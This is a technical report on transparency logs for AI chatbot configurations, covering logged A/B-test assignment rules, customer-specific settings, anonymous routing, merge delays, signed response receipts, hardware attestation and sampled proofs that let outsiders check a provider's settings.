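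The example provider should therefore use small logs for its 15 public names. It should add a map only when it gives business customers their own settings, and put only those customers in it. If it later moves a public service into a map, it should end the old log with an entry that records the move. The IETF draft recommends such a marker because an app that can't reach the map might otherwise accept the last settings in the old log as current.

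## Logging A/B tests, staged rollouts and customer-specific configurations

A lookup by name returns one current configuration, but users of the same service often have different settings. Providers test changes on a fraction of users, release them in stages and adjust settings for business customers. A difference between two users' settings therefore does not by itself show that the provider cheated.

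In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to acquire Statsig, its supplier of software for A/B tests and feature flags. Statsig had already played "a central role in how we ship", according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). After three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. Each fault had affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made one of the bugs harder for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce.

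Settings and faults also differ between sales channels. The three Claude Code faults did not affect developers who used Anthropic's models directly through its API. According to Anthropic, the August 2025 routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall in its worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

### List every variant and its assignment rule

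A log can accommodate A/B tests, staged rollouts and customer-specific configurations if everyone sees the same log and it lists every variant with the rule that assigns people to it. Witnesses ensure that everyone sees the same log. The list of variants and rules lets a user with unusual settings look them up and check whether the rule assigns those settings to them.

A/B testing software already uses rules of this kind. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* describes hashing a user's ID together with the experiment's ID to get a number between 0 and 10,000, called a bucket. Each variant is assigned a range of buckets. For experiments in the Firefox browser, Mozilla records the rule in five fields: what to randomise (such as a user ID), a label to add to the hash, the first bucket, the number of buckets in the range and the total number of buckets. The example provider could put the same fields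 under "Audience" in its log entries.

Its rule could be:

$$b = H(s \,\|\, u \,\|\, \text{experiment}) \bmod 10{,}000$$

$u$ is the user's account number, $s$ is a random 128-bit salt that the provider generates for this experiment, and "mod" takes the remainder after division, so $b$ lies between 0 and 9,999. The provider logs the hash of $s$ before the experiment starts. A plain hash is a safe commitment because nobody can guess a random 128-bit number.

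The commitment forces the provider to use one salt for everyone. Without it, the provider could try salts until one put a particular journalist in the group it wanted, which takes about 100 attempts for a 1% group, and then show that salt only to the journalist.

The provider could still try many salts before committing to one. About 60% of all salts would keep 50 known auditors out of a 1% group. To prevent this, the rule can add to the hash a second random number that a public randomness service will publish at a stated time after the entry appears. A provider that disliked the result could only cancel the experiment and start again, and the log would show the cancellation.

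### How users check their own group

Suppose the provider tests a new sentence about medicines on buckets 0 to 99. A user notices a change in the answers and asks the app to check. The app fetches the log entry, requests $s$ from the provider and does the following:

1. Hash $s$ and compare the result with the commitment in the log.
2. Calculate $b$ from $s$, the account number and the experiment's name.
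3. Find the variant that owns bucket $b$, and compare it with the one named in the response's receipt, a signed label that a later section describes.

If $b$ is 63, the user should get the new sentence. If $b$ is 4,217 but the receipt still lists the new sentence, that receipt alone proves that the provider broke its rule.

For this check the provider has to reveal the salt, the bucket ranges and the user's own account number. Once one user has the salt, others can get it, and they could then open new accounts until one landed in the test group, or work out the group of anyone whose account number they knew. Account numbers should therefore be random and private, unlike email addresses. A provider that needs to keep the salt secret can replace the hash with a verifiable random function, which lets it prove one user's bucket without helping anyone calculate another's.

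Chrome assigns users to experiment groups on their own devices. According to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, the browser downloads a file of current experiments every 30 minutes, and its request includes only its version number and operating system. It then picks its groups using a random number stored on the device. Firefox has a page where users can read the public names and descriptions of their experiments, according to Mozilla's *NimbusEnrollment*. A chatbot's app could offer a similar page, but because the provider's servers apply the settings, the page would show only which settings they are supposed to use.

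### A rollout from 1% to 100%

If the test goes well, the provider extends the new sentence to everyone in three stages, each with its own log entry and the same salt:

| Stage | Buckets | Requests a day | Expected in a sample of 2,000 responses | Range covering 99.7% of samples if the log is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0–99 | 200,000 | 20 | 7–33 |
| 10% | 0–999 | 2 million | 200 | 160–240 |
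| 100% | 0–9,999 | 20 million | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A user in bucket 63 gets the new sentence at the first stage, a user in bucket 731 at the second, and a user in bucket 4,217 at the third. Users who have the new sentence keep it as the rollout expands. Optimizely warns that lowering a variant's share and then raising it again can move users between groups, so a provider that withdraws a faulty variant should log any restart as a new experiment.

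An auditor who has receipts but not account numbers can't check buckets one by one, but can count how many responses came from the new variant. For $n$ responses and a logged share $p$, the expected count is $np$ and its standard deviation, the typical distance from that count, is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{2{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 4.4$$

If the auditor finds 100 responses in a sample of 2,000 from a variant logged at 1%, the count is 18 standard deviations too high. The probability of this happening by chance is below 1 in $10^{37}$, so the log is wrong, and the true share is probably near 5%. Detecting smaller discrepancies takes larger samples. If the true share were 1.5%, the same sample would contain about 30 responses from the variant, which is within the normal range. The auditor would need about 10,000 responses to have a 95% chance of noticing the discrepancy.

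These figures assume that each response comes from a separately chosen user. If the auditor instead collects 100 responses from each of 20 people, anyone in the test group contributes 100 responses from the new variant, because users stay in their group. The chance that the 20 include at least one such person is 18%, and in that case the auditor would accuse an honest provider. Faults can also cluster by user. In August 2025, some Anthropic users had serious problems while others saw normal performance, partly because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too.

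Volunteers who send in strange answers also make a poor sample. If people in the test group were five times as likely to report a response as everyone else, a rollout that really was 1% would account for about 96 of every 2,000 reports, rather than 20.

The auditor should therefore recruit users before the rollout begins, pick 2,000 of them at random and select one response from each before anyone has read it. All the responses should come from the same rollout stage and from the regions that the log entry covers. The recruits need not resemble the general public, because the hash assigns groups independently of age, politics or any other trait. The count still relies on truthful receipts. Statistical tests on the responses, which a later section covers, can help detect false receipts.

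### Settings for a single customer

The settings for the example provider's 5,000 business customers depend on their contracts rather than on bucket ranges. Each customer needs its own commitment in the map of customer names. If the provider committed to a single file of everyone's settings, it could not prove one customer's settings without showing that customer all the others. With separate commitments, the provider can give a hospital group only that group's settings and salt, plus a proof that its commitment is in the map. The group's software can check the settings and salt against the commitment, verify the proof, and compare the settings with the contract.

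The map's size would reveal roughly how many customers the provider has, and a new commitment would reveal that some customer's settings had changed. To hide both, the provider can pad the map to 8,192 names with commitments to the word "empty" and replace every commitment with a freshly salted one each hour. Outsiders then see 8,192 new values every hour, whether or not any settings have changed. If the provider outgrows the map, it can double the size, which reveals only that it has passed 8,192 customers.

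This padding is an exception to the ban on fake entries and is acceptable only if a regulator receives the content and salt behind all 8,192 commitments. The regulator can then count the real customers and see whose settings changed.

A customer will notice if the provider weakens its settings against the customer's wishes, but the customer may also ask for weaker settings. Suppose a dietary supplement shop wants its chatbot to talk more freely about doses, and the provider raises the shop's medical-risk threshold from 0.80 to 0.95. Both parties are content, but the shop's visitors, who might be harmed, cannot see the private log entry for this change.

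The provider should therefore log public limits on private settings, for example that no customer's medical-risk threshold may exceed 0.85. The regulator, or another escrow reviewer independent of both parties, should check every private entry against these limits, using software to compare the numbers. A cryptographic range proof could also show the public that a hidden threshold is within the limit without revealing it, though this usually requires a different kind of commitment from the hashes used here.

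Prompts are harder to check, because a customer's prompt could tell the model to describe doses in slang that the filter doesn't recognise. If each customer changed its prompt once a month, the reviewer would receive about 165 new prompts a day, which would take more than 27 hours to read at ten minutes each. The reviewer would need several staff, or software that picks out the prompts most likely to affect safety. The provider should also publish how many customers have looser settings than the public default, so that readers know how common the exceptions are without knowing who has them.

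### Variants aimed at one person

A provider could list every variant, as the rule requires, and still include one that applies only to a single journalist. *Privacy Pass In-Band Key Consistency Checks* (Pauly and Wood, 2023) identifies the same weakness in a system of anonymous access tokens, where an intermediary forwards a user's request for tokens only if the request names a key on the token issuer's list. If that list can grow without limit, the issuer could give every user a different key, and every request would still pass the check. The paper recommends rejecting issuers that list too many keys.

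A configuration log needs similar limits. If the example provider's 20 million daily requests come from 4 million people, the provider could promise to run at most 20 variants of a service at once and to give each one to at least 10,000 people. The 1% stage of its rollout would meet that minimum, with 40,000 people. It would be reasonable to exempt variants that only the provider's own staff receive, and configurations for customers with few users, because those customers can inspect their own settings.

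Variants should also have a minimum duration. *Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, 2023) warns that a server can split users into small groups by changing keys often. Similarly, a prompt that the example provider kept live for one second would reach only about 230 requests. An hour would be a reasonable minimum, with an exemption for emergency rollbacks.

A user's combination of test groups can identify them even when each group is large. The Register (2020) reported a concern that Google could identify a Chrome browser by the combination of experiments running in it. Google replied that the browser reports only some of its experiments, and that their combined state is non-identifying. If the example provider ran 22 independent tests, each on half its users, there would be about 4.2 million combinations, or roughly one per user. The minimum group size should therefore apply to each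 combination of variants. The provider can limit the number of combinations by using the same hash for several tests and giving each test separate buckets, so that no user is in more than one of those tests.

None of these limits helps if the servers ignore the assignment rule for people they recognise. An auditor's login, payment card or internet address could trigger a more cautious configuration. *Anonymous routing* makes this much harder by concealing who sent a request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company does this for AI requests from its devices:

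- Each request carries a single-use credential made with a *blind signature*. The signer approves a number without seeing it, so it can later recognise its own signature but not the user it signed for.
- A relay run by another company passes on the encrypted request and hides the device's internet address.
- A load balancer offers the device a small set of servers without knowing who is asking.

Apple designed this requirement to stop attackers from steering a chosen person's data to a server they had hacked. It would also prevent a provider from steering an auditor to a server with special settings. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company has kept the requirement while extending the system to Google's data centres.

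Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar design, but some features send requests straight to Meta's servers, which may reveal the user's IP address. For those features, Meta relies on random selection of servers, a minimum number of servers to choose from, and strict limits on retries. Without the retry limit, an insider could keep breaking the connection until the user reached a particular machine. If one server in 100 had special settings, a limit of three attempts would keep the chance of reaching it to about 3%.

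Anonymous routing conflicts with the assignment rule above, since a server that doesn't know the account number can't calculate the bucket. The user's app can calculate it instead, as Chrome does, and send only the variant's name, which 40,000 people would share at the 1% stage. The server also can't look up a user's earlier messages, so the app has to send the conversation with each request, as WhatsApp's does.

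The protection depends on how well the provider builds it. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the software on Apple's devices and found that each single-use token is derived from a longer-lived one. A server that receives both, along with the token's salt, can link requests from the same device but cannot identify whose device it is. Apple gives all three only to the server that processes the request. The study also found that some single-use tokens could be used two to five times. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, and found that timing differences in the relay might reveal users under particular conditions, but rated this hard to exploit.

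Even with perfect routing, the provider can still recognize an auditor's requests by their content. Sending the same 500 test questions every Monday makes this easy, so the questions should vary and resemble those that ordinary users ask.

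## Setting how soon a change must appear in the log

Users looking up a variant and auditors counting variants need the entries to be in the log already. The example provider's servers ensure this by rejecting settings that lack an entry. Other providers may prefer to put a setting live first and log it later, which is faster but gives users weaker evidence.

| Order of events | What a user can check at the moment of use | What a log outage does to the service |
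|---|---|---|
| Log first, then serve | The entry is in a witnessed tree | Blocks new changes, while answers continue under the old settings |
| Serve on a signed promise of later inclusion | The operator has promised to add the entry | Changes continue while the operator can still sign promises, but entries may miss their deadline |
| Serve first, log afterwards | Nothing about the newest setting | None, because entries wait in a queue |

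Serving a change before logging it is the easiest option to build. But a provider that regretted a change could delete its entry from the queue, and a crash could also erase it. Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a system that confirms a record before storing it can't guarantee that the record will survive an immediate crash.

### The signed promise in Certificate Transparency

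Under RFC 6962, a log that accepts a web certificate must immediately promise to add it, and must do so within the log's maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains why logs make this promise. If a log published one tree a day and certificate authorities had to wait for it, a new certificate would take 12 hours on average instead of seconds. A website whose certificate had just expired could be offline for a day. Authorities also gained little from logging, so Google made it as easy for them as it could.

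Allowing a merge delay weakened the check, because an auditor can demand proof only once the delay has passed. A dishonest authority working with two dishonest logs can put a recent time on every false certificate, so that the browser always sees a promise that is not yet due.

Promises would be even weaker for the example provider, because it runs its own log and would be promising itself to publish its own change. Witnesses couldn't hold it to that promise, since they never see entries that are waiting to be added to the log.

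Honest operators can also break their promises, for example by failing to save pending certificates to permanent storage. Cloudflare considers this perhaps the greatest risk to a log's integrity. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) presents log software that avoids the problem. Sunlight holds each request, adds a batch of certificates to the tree every second, and only then replies. The reply is still formatted as a promise because browsers expect one, but the certificate is already in the tree. Requests take about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most, according to Valsorda's *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (2024).

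Browser makers have tightened their limits for tile-based logs. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced a maximum merge delay of one minute, and Apple has the same rule. Both rules still allow a short delay. A log could reserve an entry's position and publish the entry slightly later, and even a published entry takes time to reach readers through caches.

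The rules for a configuration log should specify exactly what must happen by the deadline. *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion on Chrome's policy list, notes that RFC 6962 is unclear on this point. At a minimum, the operator must have signed a tree head that covers the entry, but it could do so without publishing the tree head. By the example provider's deadline, anyone should be able to download both the entry and a witnessed tree head that covers it.

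Each Sunlight log runs on a single server, so it will be down more often than a log spread across several. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued in the same thread as Valsorda's announcement that certificates should probably carry promises from more logs to compensate. Valsorda disagreed, because existing certificates stay valid during an outage and authorities can use another log, as the example provider can.

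### A bad setting that lasts six hours

Suppose the example provider puts changes into service on a promise to log them within 24 hours. At 09:00 on Monday, it adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to recommend a partner's painkiller. It removes the line at 15:00. If traffic is even through the day, the assistant answers 5 million requests in those six hours.

The rules allow the operator to publish the entry as late as 09:00 on Tuesday. The change then stays on record, and a patient who took the wrong painkiller could use the entry in court years later. But nobody outside the company could have warned users or switched to another assistant while the line was live. The entry for the withdrawal has its own deadline of 15:00 on Tuesday, so for six hours that day the log could wrongly show the line as current. A provider could repeat this every day with a new instruction, withdrawing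 each one before anyone read it.

With a five-minute limit, the entry appears by 09:05, after about 69,000 requests. If a monitor's software flags it at once and a person takes ten minutes to read it, the monitor can send a warning at 09:15. By then the assistant has answered about 208,000 of the 5 million requests, or about 4%. A hospital group could then turn the assistant off for the rest of the day.

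A transparency log works only if someone is watching it, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out for software packages. The unauthorised Grok edit of May 2025 went live at about 3:15 a.m. If the only person who reads the monitor's output starts work at nine, such an edit goes unread for almost six hours, however quickly the log records it. A provider that shortens its merge delay should therefore also pay for a monitor with staff on call at night.

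The limit must also be much shorter than the time a setting stays live. The example provider keeps every variant live for at least an hour, apart from emergency rollbacks, so a five-minute limit gives readers at least 55 minutes to see the entry while the variant is live. Logging a change before it takes effect removes the delay and allows advance notice. For example, the provider can log a routine prompt edit at 09:00 with a start time of 10:00.

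### What waiting costs

Logging each change before making it delays the change, partly because a disk takes time to store the record. Beshane measured this delay with a prototype that records whether a rule allowed or blocked an AI request, and returns a signed acknowledgement. On an Apple M4 Pro chip with four simultaneous workers, the median wait was 0.14 milliseconds if the software replied before the disk had stored the record, and 16 milliseconds if it waited. Waiting for the disk also reduced throughput from about 27,200 records a second to about 242. More workers did not help, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight.

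At 4 milliseconds each, the example provider's 200 daily changes would need less than a second of disk time a day. Logging all 20 million daily requests this way would exceed the prototype's limit in the busiest hours, since requests average 231 a second. Beshane tested a single computer, without network delays or witnesses. The acknowledgement indicates whether the record was safely on disk, a feature worth copying in any log that sometimes replies before saving the record.

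Joining a public tree takes longer, partly because log software collects entries into batches. Transparency.dev's *Tessera Storage Performance* gives figures for Tessera, an open-source library for building tile-based logs that Google uses for its log of Android apps:

| Set-up | Entries per second | Average time to join the tree | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cloud server with a managed database | 2,000 | 0.6 s | 0.8 s |
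| Small cloud server storing files | 1,600 | 1.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Server with fast solid-state drives | 10,600 | 3.1 s | 3.6 s |
| Server with hard disks | 2,900 | 6.0 s | 6.6 s |

These tests pushed each machine hard. The example provider writes one entry every seven minutes, so its waits should be near the low end.

Collecting witness signatures adds a few seconds of delay. *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, a discussion on Sigsum's mailing list, describes a plan to accept 5 to 10 seconds so that a log could collect them. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore says that people who submit to the new version of its log of software signatures wait a few seconds for an inclusion proof, and it considers the delay worthwhile for stronger security and reliability.

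The provider's software has to wait until the log publishes the change. Transparency.dev's *Tessera* explains that a new entry is at first only in memory, where a crash would destroy it. The library then saves it with a permanent position, adds it to the tree, and finally publishes a tree head that covers it. By default, the library replies once it has saved the entry, before the tree includes it, so the provider should use the option that waits for publication. If too few witnesses sign, the library publishes no tree head, and the change has to wait or go to the backup log.

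A delay of up to ten seconds per change is reasonable. A rollout in three stages, each with its own entry, would take up to half a minute longer. Even when the provider is replacing a dangerous filter, the old one would handle only about 2,300 more requests.

### Emergency fixes

So the wait is not a good reason to skip the log in an emergency, but a log outage can be. For example, the provider might discover at 02:00 that its medical filter is letting through advice on overdoses when neither of its logs is accepting entries.

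A provider can prepare for urgent changes by logging a "safe mode" in advance, with strict thresholds and no tools, in an entry that allows servers to switch to it at any time. The servers then already hold the proof they need, and the provider logs afterwards when they switched. If safe mode doesn't cover the problem, two senior staff could approve an unlogged fix, with a signed copy sent to the regulator. The servers should drop that fix and return to safe mode if its entry isn't in a log within, say, four hours, so that the fix doesn't stay in place because the provider forgot to log it.

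Web engineers have also planned for a slow route and a fast one. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates for TLS* (2023) proposed certificates that would take about an hour to issue because they first had to be added to a tree. Anyone who needed a certificate sooner would use another mechanism. The version in IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) lets a website obtain a second, smaller certificate for the same log entry after a delay.

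Other fixes are dangerous to publish immediately. Suppose users get past the medical filter by writing doses in Roman numerals, and the provider adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to read these as ordinary numbers. Publishing that line right away would reveal the trick while the provider's other services were still vulnerable to it.

The provider should log the change at once but publish the new prompt's text later. The log entry contains a salted commitment to the text, the prompt's start time and a date by which the provider will publish the text and salt. An escrow reviewer receives both on the day the change is logged. Once they are published, anyone can check the text against the commitment. Until then, outsiders can use the start time to connect odd answers with the change.

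Fourteen days is a sensible maximum. Makers of phone software may need longer because they have to wait for people to install an update, but an AI provider controls its own servers and can usually fix them all within days.

Without further limits, a provider could delay publishing the text of any embarrassing prompt edit by labeling it a security fix. The example provider, which makes about 910 edits to prompts and tool lists per quarter, could promise to delay the text of no more than 18 of them (2%) and report the number in its quarterly completeness statement. The escrow reviewer should be able to order immediate publication if the text reveals no weakness, and should have to sign any extension, which gets its own log entry. The log's admission rules can reject any delayed entry that lacks a publication date, and any new delayed entry while an old one is overdue. The provider could still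 log an urgent fix during that time by including its full text.

### Old proofs and expired settings

A provider that logs a change quickly can still present an old entry. If it replaces a cautious prompt with a looser one on Tuesday, its servers could keep sending users Monday's entry and proof. Security engineers call this a *replay*. Beshane's prototype does not defend against a similar trick, in which an operator restores an older, valid copy of all its records.

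The usual defence is an expiry time. RFC 6962 requires a log to supply a tree head no older than its merge delay, so a 24-hour merge delay also allows replays for a day. The example provider's apps should instead follow the rule suggested earlier for the regulator's software and distrust a tree head whose newest witness signatures are more than an hour old. A replay could then affect at most about 830,000 requests. A ten-minute expiry would reduce that to 139,000, but a failure of the log or its witnesses lasting more than ten minutes would leave every app without a valid proof.

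An expiry time can therefore turn a log outage into an outage of the whole assistant, even when the provider logs first. The operator can make this unlikely by having its tree head signed again every ten minutes. With a one-hour expiry, a failure would then have to last at least 50 minutes before it affected apps. If it did, apps should warn users that the settings are unconfirmed but keep working, since someone may urgently need an answer.

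Sigstore avoids periodic re-signing for software because it burdens both the signer and the people who check signatures, who must keep fetching new certificates. Sigstore relies instead on a timestamp showing that the signer's certificate was valid when the signature was made. That suits a program, which doesn't change after its release. But a timestamp wouldn't reveal a replay of Monday's prompt, because that prompt was valid on Monday. Re-signing is also less of a burden for a chatbot's app, because the app contacts the provider with every question and can receive a fresh tree head with the answer.

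Another way to handle web certificates that become unsafe before they expire is to *revoke* them. At first, browsers could ask an authority whether a certificate was still good, but this slowed connections and showed the authority which sites people visited. Educated Guesswork recounts that engineers then tried having websites fetch the authority's signed answer and pass it to browsers, but browsers settled on centrally distributed lists of revoked certificates.

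A list of every replaced configuration would be a poor fit because it would grow by almost 200 entries a day, and checking for the latest entry does the same job. A short revocation list is still useful for settings that the provider must never use again, such as a filter version with a known hole or anything signed with a stolen key. Suppose an engineer rolls back to last month's configuration during an incident and logs the rollback correctly. The entry and its proof would be fresh, but the old filter would still have the hole. If the servers check the revocation list before loading settings, they will refuse the old configuration. The list also needs an expiry time, or a server could keep relying on a copy from before the filter was revoked.

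## Linking each AI response to a logged configuration

A configuration log can be complete, witnessed and up to date without proving anything about a particular answer. Suppose the example provider's assistant gives a user dangerous advice about a painkiller at 14:20 on 20 November. The log records which prompt and filter the servers were supposed to use at that time, but not whether the server behind this answer used them, or even whether the assistant gave the answer. The provider could blame a test variant or a bug, or claim that a screenshot of the answer was faked.

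Some services already label their responses. Microsoft tells developers who use its hosted models to watch a field called `system_fingerprint` for changes in the systems behind the model. But the label is unsigned and doesn't point to a public record, so it shows at most that something has changed.

### The contents of a receipt

A receipt is a short record that the provider signs and sends with an answer, naming the log entry that applied. The example provider's receipts could contain these fields:

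| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Format version | 4 |
| Variant number, for A/B tests and rollouts | 4 |
| Service name, such as `chat-consumer/eu` | 16 |
| Configuration identifier (the hash of the log entry) | 32 |
| The entry's position in the log | 8 |
| Tree head (log size and root hash) | 40 |
| Hash of the request | 32 |
| Hash of the response | 32 |
| Time | 8 |
| Signature | 64 |

The request hash covers what the user's app sent, and the log entry covers what the provider added, such as the system prompt. The request and response hashes also include a *nonce*, a random number that the app picks for each request and that works like the salt in a commitment.

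Each receipt takes 240 bytes, so 20 million answers a day would produce 4.8 gigabytes of receipts. After a year, an inclusion proof would add as many as 17 hashes, bringing each receipt to 784 bytes and the daily total to 15.7 gigabytes. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format with receipts of similar size, typically less than a kilobyte. At the signing speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for witnesses, one processor core would take about 30 minutes to produce 20 million signatures.

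Most receipts can leave out the proof, because all answers under the same log entry and tree head share one, which the app can fetch once and reuse. A receipt meant for a court needs the proof and the witnesses' signatures, because the log may be offline by then. With five quantum-resistant signatures, the package would be about 13 kilobytes.

Chat assistants usually show an answer piece by piece, before anyone can hash the whole text. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) handles this by linking the pieces in a hash chain, like the one described earlier for log entries. The chain starts from the request's hash, and the signature covers its final value. If someone drops, reorders or cuts off part of the answer, a user who recomputes the chain gets a value that doesn't match the signed one.

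### Checking a receipt

The user's app makes five checks:

1. Verify the signature with the provider's public key before relying on any field.
2. Hash the saved request and answer with the nonce, and compare the results with the receipt.
3. Check that five of the seven witnesses have signed the tree head, and that their newest signatures are less than an hour old.
4. Use the inclusion proof to confirm that the log entry is in that tree.
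5. Confirm that the entry is the latest one for this service, that its start time has passed, and that the assignment rule gives this user the variant named.

The public key should be in the log. If the app fetched it from the provider's website, the site could give one user a different key. In the last check, the app should also accept the previous entry for a few minutes after each change, because servers don't all switch at the same moment.

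The app must also detect missing receipts, or the provider could omit them from answers it might want to disown. In Guan's format, an app can mark the receipt as required, and a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Guan tested the format on one computer with a simulated model, and a typical check took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds.

Receipts also expose resellers that substitute a cheaper model. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial AI services in use across 187 research papers. In that audit, 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check of which model they ran. A reseller can't forge the original provider's signature. It also can't add an instruction to the request unnoticed, because the request hash can record which fields the user left empty.

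### What the signature shows

A valid receipt shows only that someone with the provider's key claimed that this configuration produced this answer to this request, not that the claim is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that such a receipt comes from the party that users want to check for cheating. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) likewise warns that a producer with a valid key can sign a false report.

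The receipt is still useful because the provider can't take it back. Suppose the provider secretly adds a line to its prompt recommending a partner's painkiller, while its receipts name a logged prompt without that line. If an employee leaks the server records a year later, every user who kept a receipt has a false statement signed by the provider, which can't claim that these users were in a test group or invented their conversations. Receipts deter this kind of lie only to the extent that a leak, an investigation or an outside test is likely to expose it.

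Linking a response to a logged configuration requires a public-key signature. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses a secret key to sign records of an AI agent's tool calls, and anyone who checks the records needs the same key. This is enough to catch a model that invents a tool call, because the model never gets the key. A shared key would not settle a dispute between a user and a provider, since either could have made the record.

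Receipts can also be false by accident. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers, and a receipt written by the router would have listed the intended server's settings. The server that generates the answer should therefore hash the settings it has actually loaded.

Tsyrulnikov sorts a receipt's fields by what outside evidence could confirm them. Users who kept their conversation can recompute the request and response hashes. They can compare the model's hash with a known one, but a match shows only which model the receipt names. They have to trust the signer about the time. Claims about the machine need evidence from its hardware.

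### Attestation by the hardware

An *attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a machine. The processor *measures* the software by hashing it as the machine starts, then signs the hash. It also encrypts the machine's memory so the operators can't read or alter the running program.

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a service that already connects attestation to a public log. The company runs AI models on protected machines, and a connection works as follows:

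1. Before a release, Tinfoil writes a configuration file that names the software versions and contains a commitment to the model's weights. An automated build calculates the measurement that a machine with this file should produce and publishes it in Sigstore's log.
2. When a machine starts, its processor measures the firmware, the core of the operating system and a hash of the configuration file. The startup software checks the file against that hash, and the weights against the commitment in the file.
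3. The user's software requests the attestation, verifies the chip maker's signature and compares the measurement with the one in the log.
4. It also checks that the encrypted connection ends inside the measured machine. If any check fails, it sends no data.

The user's software can refuse an unlogged configuration, as a browser refuses an unlogged certificate. The log shows which program was built, but not that it matches the published source code. Tinfoil therefore makes its builds reproducible, so an auditor can rebuild the program from that code and compare measurements.

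The example provider can't copy this design directly, because it changes its settings 200 times a day and can't restart every server each time. It can instead have the processor measure the *loader*, the program that reads new settings and rejects any without a witnessed log entry. Outsiders then no longer have to trust that the provider has left this check on, because switching it off would change the measurement, but they still need someone independent to inspect the loader's code. The loader should also create the receipt-signing key inside protected memory, so only measured software can sign receipts. Tsyrulnikov requires this kind of link for any receipt offered as evidence of what ran on protected hardware.

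The startup measurement still doesn't cover settings that bypass the loader. If a server reads feature flags from an internal database while it runs, the measurement stays the same whatever the flags are. Intel's version of the technology, TDX, has extra registers for hashes of things loaded later. Tsyrulnikov's format makes the relevant registers optional, so a verifier has to require them.

Attestation also depends on the chip's secrets being protected from people with physical access to it. Someone who extracted its signing key could produce valid attestations for software that isn't running. Tsyrulnikov says that a hardware flaw voids the guarantee, and the format has no way to revoke compromised machines. The example provider rents its servers, so its own staff can't tamper with the chips, but the cloud company's staff could.

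An attestation also doesn't cover services outside the measured machine. If the medical filter runs elsewhere, the main server's attestation can show that the server calls the filter, but not which threshold the filter applies. Tinfoil addresses this by having each protected machine verify the next one before forwarding a request. Phala, which also sells access to models on protected hardware, warns that agent tools, browser automation and usage tracking need separate trust decisions. Tsyrulnikov's receipts don't cover the graphics chips that do most of a model's computing, though Tinfoil's machines check their graphics chips at startup.

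The largest providers do not yet offer this to developers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such protection for their models, and that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not expose it to customers. It estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. Apple, Google and Meta have built attested systems for some consumer features, which the next section describes.

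### Proving a sample of answers

In *verifiable computation*, the provider proves that a committed program produced a given output, and the verifier doesn't have to rerun the program or see its secrets. The proof can come from protected hardware or from pure cryptography, which is much slower. Proving every answer takes too much computation for large models, so recent work relies on samples.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, start from the observation that a provider can save much money by swapping in a cheaper model only if it does so often. A small random sample should then catch it. Their method has four steps:

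1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights at full numerical precision.
2. For each answer, the server records the scores from which the model chose each word, and sends the user a commitment to them.
3. An auditor posing as an ordinary user asks a question, receives the answer, and only then demands a proof.
4. The provider reruns the question at full precision, keeping the same word choices, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones.

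Graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so an exact match is impossible. But a substitute model or lower-precision arithmetic produces many more large differences. In tests, the method flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, and 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the right model at lower precision. Guo and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate at under 1 in 100,000.

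Even a 1% detection rate is enough against frequent cheating. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, the chance that 3,000 audits all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.10 \times 0.01)^{3{,}000} \approx 5\%$$

Recording the scores and committing to them reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0% on the four models tested, which Guo and colleagues summarise in the abstract as under 1%. This figure excludes the proofs, which took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary answers. They consider that overhead negligible for a service with billions of requests a day. For the example provider, 3,000 audits a day would take at least as much machine time as 1.2 million answers, or 6% of its traffic. Spreading the 3,000 audits over a month would reduce this to 0.2%. In the abstract, Guo and colleagues also promise auditing without trusted hardware, but they ran the prototype's proof step inside an Intel TDX machine, so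 the chip still has to be trustworthy.

*IMMACULATE* is poorly suited to detecting the changes a configuration log is meant to expose. It commits to the model's weights but not to a system prompt, so a builder would have to add the logged prompt to the proof. Adding a line to a prompt also saves no money, so a provider has no need to do it often. If the provider did so for one request in 10,000, the chance that 3,000 random audits included an affected request would be only 26%. A provider that could recognise the auditor would avoid detection altogether.

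Song's *FlashProve-Next* is closer to what a configuration log needs, because its commitment covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words as well as the weights. A log entry could contain that commitment, and each proof would refer to it. But a proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is far smaller than a commercial assistant. At the default setting, the system also accepts answers in which just under half of the words break the committed rule, so a provider could insert a 20-word pharmacy advertisement into a 200-word answer. The proof does not cover separate filters, so it would not reveal a changed medical-risk threshold.

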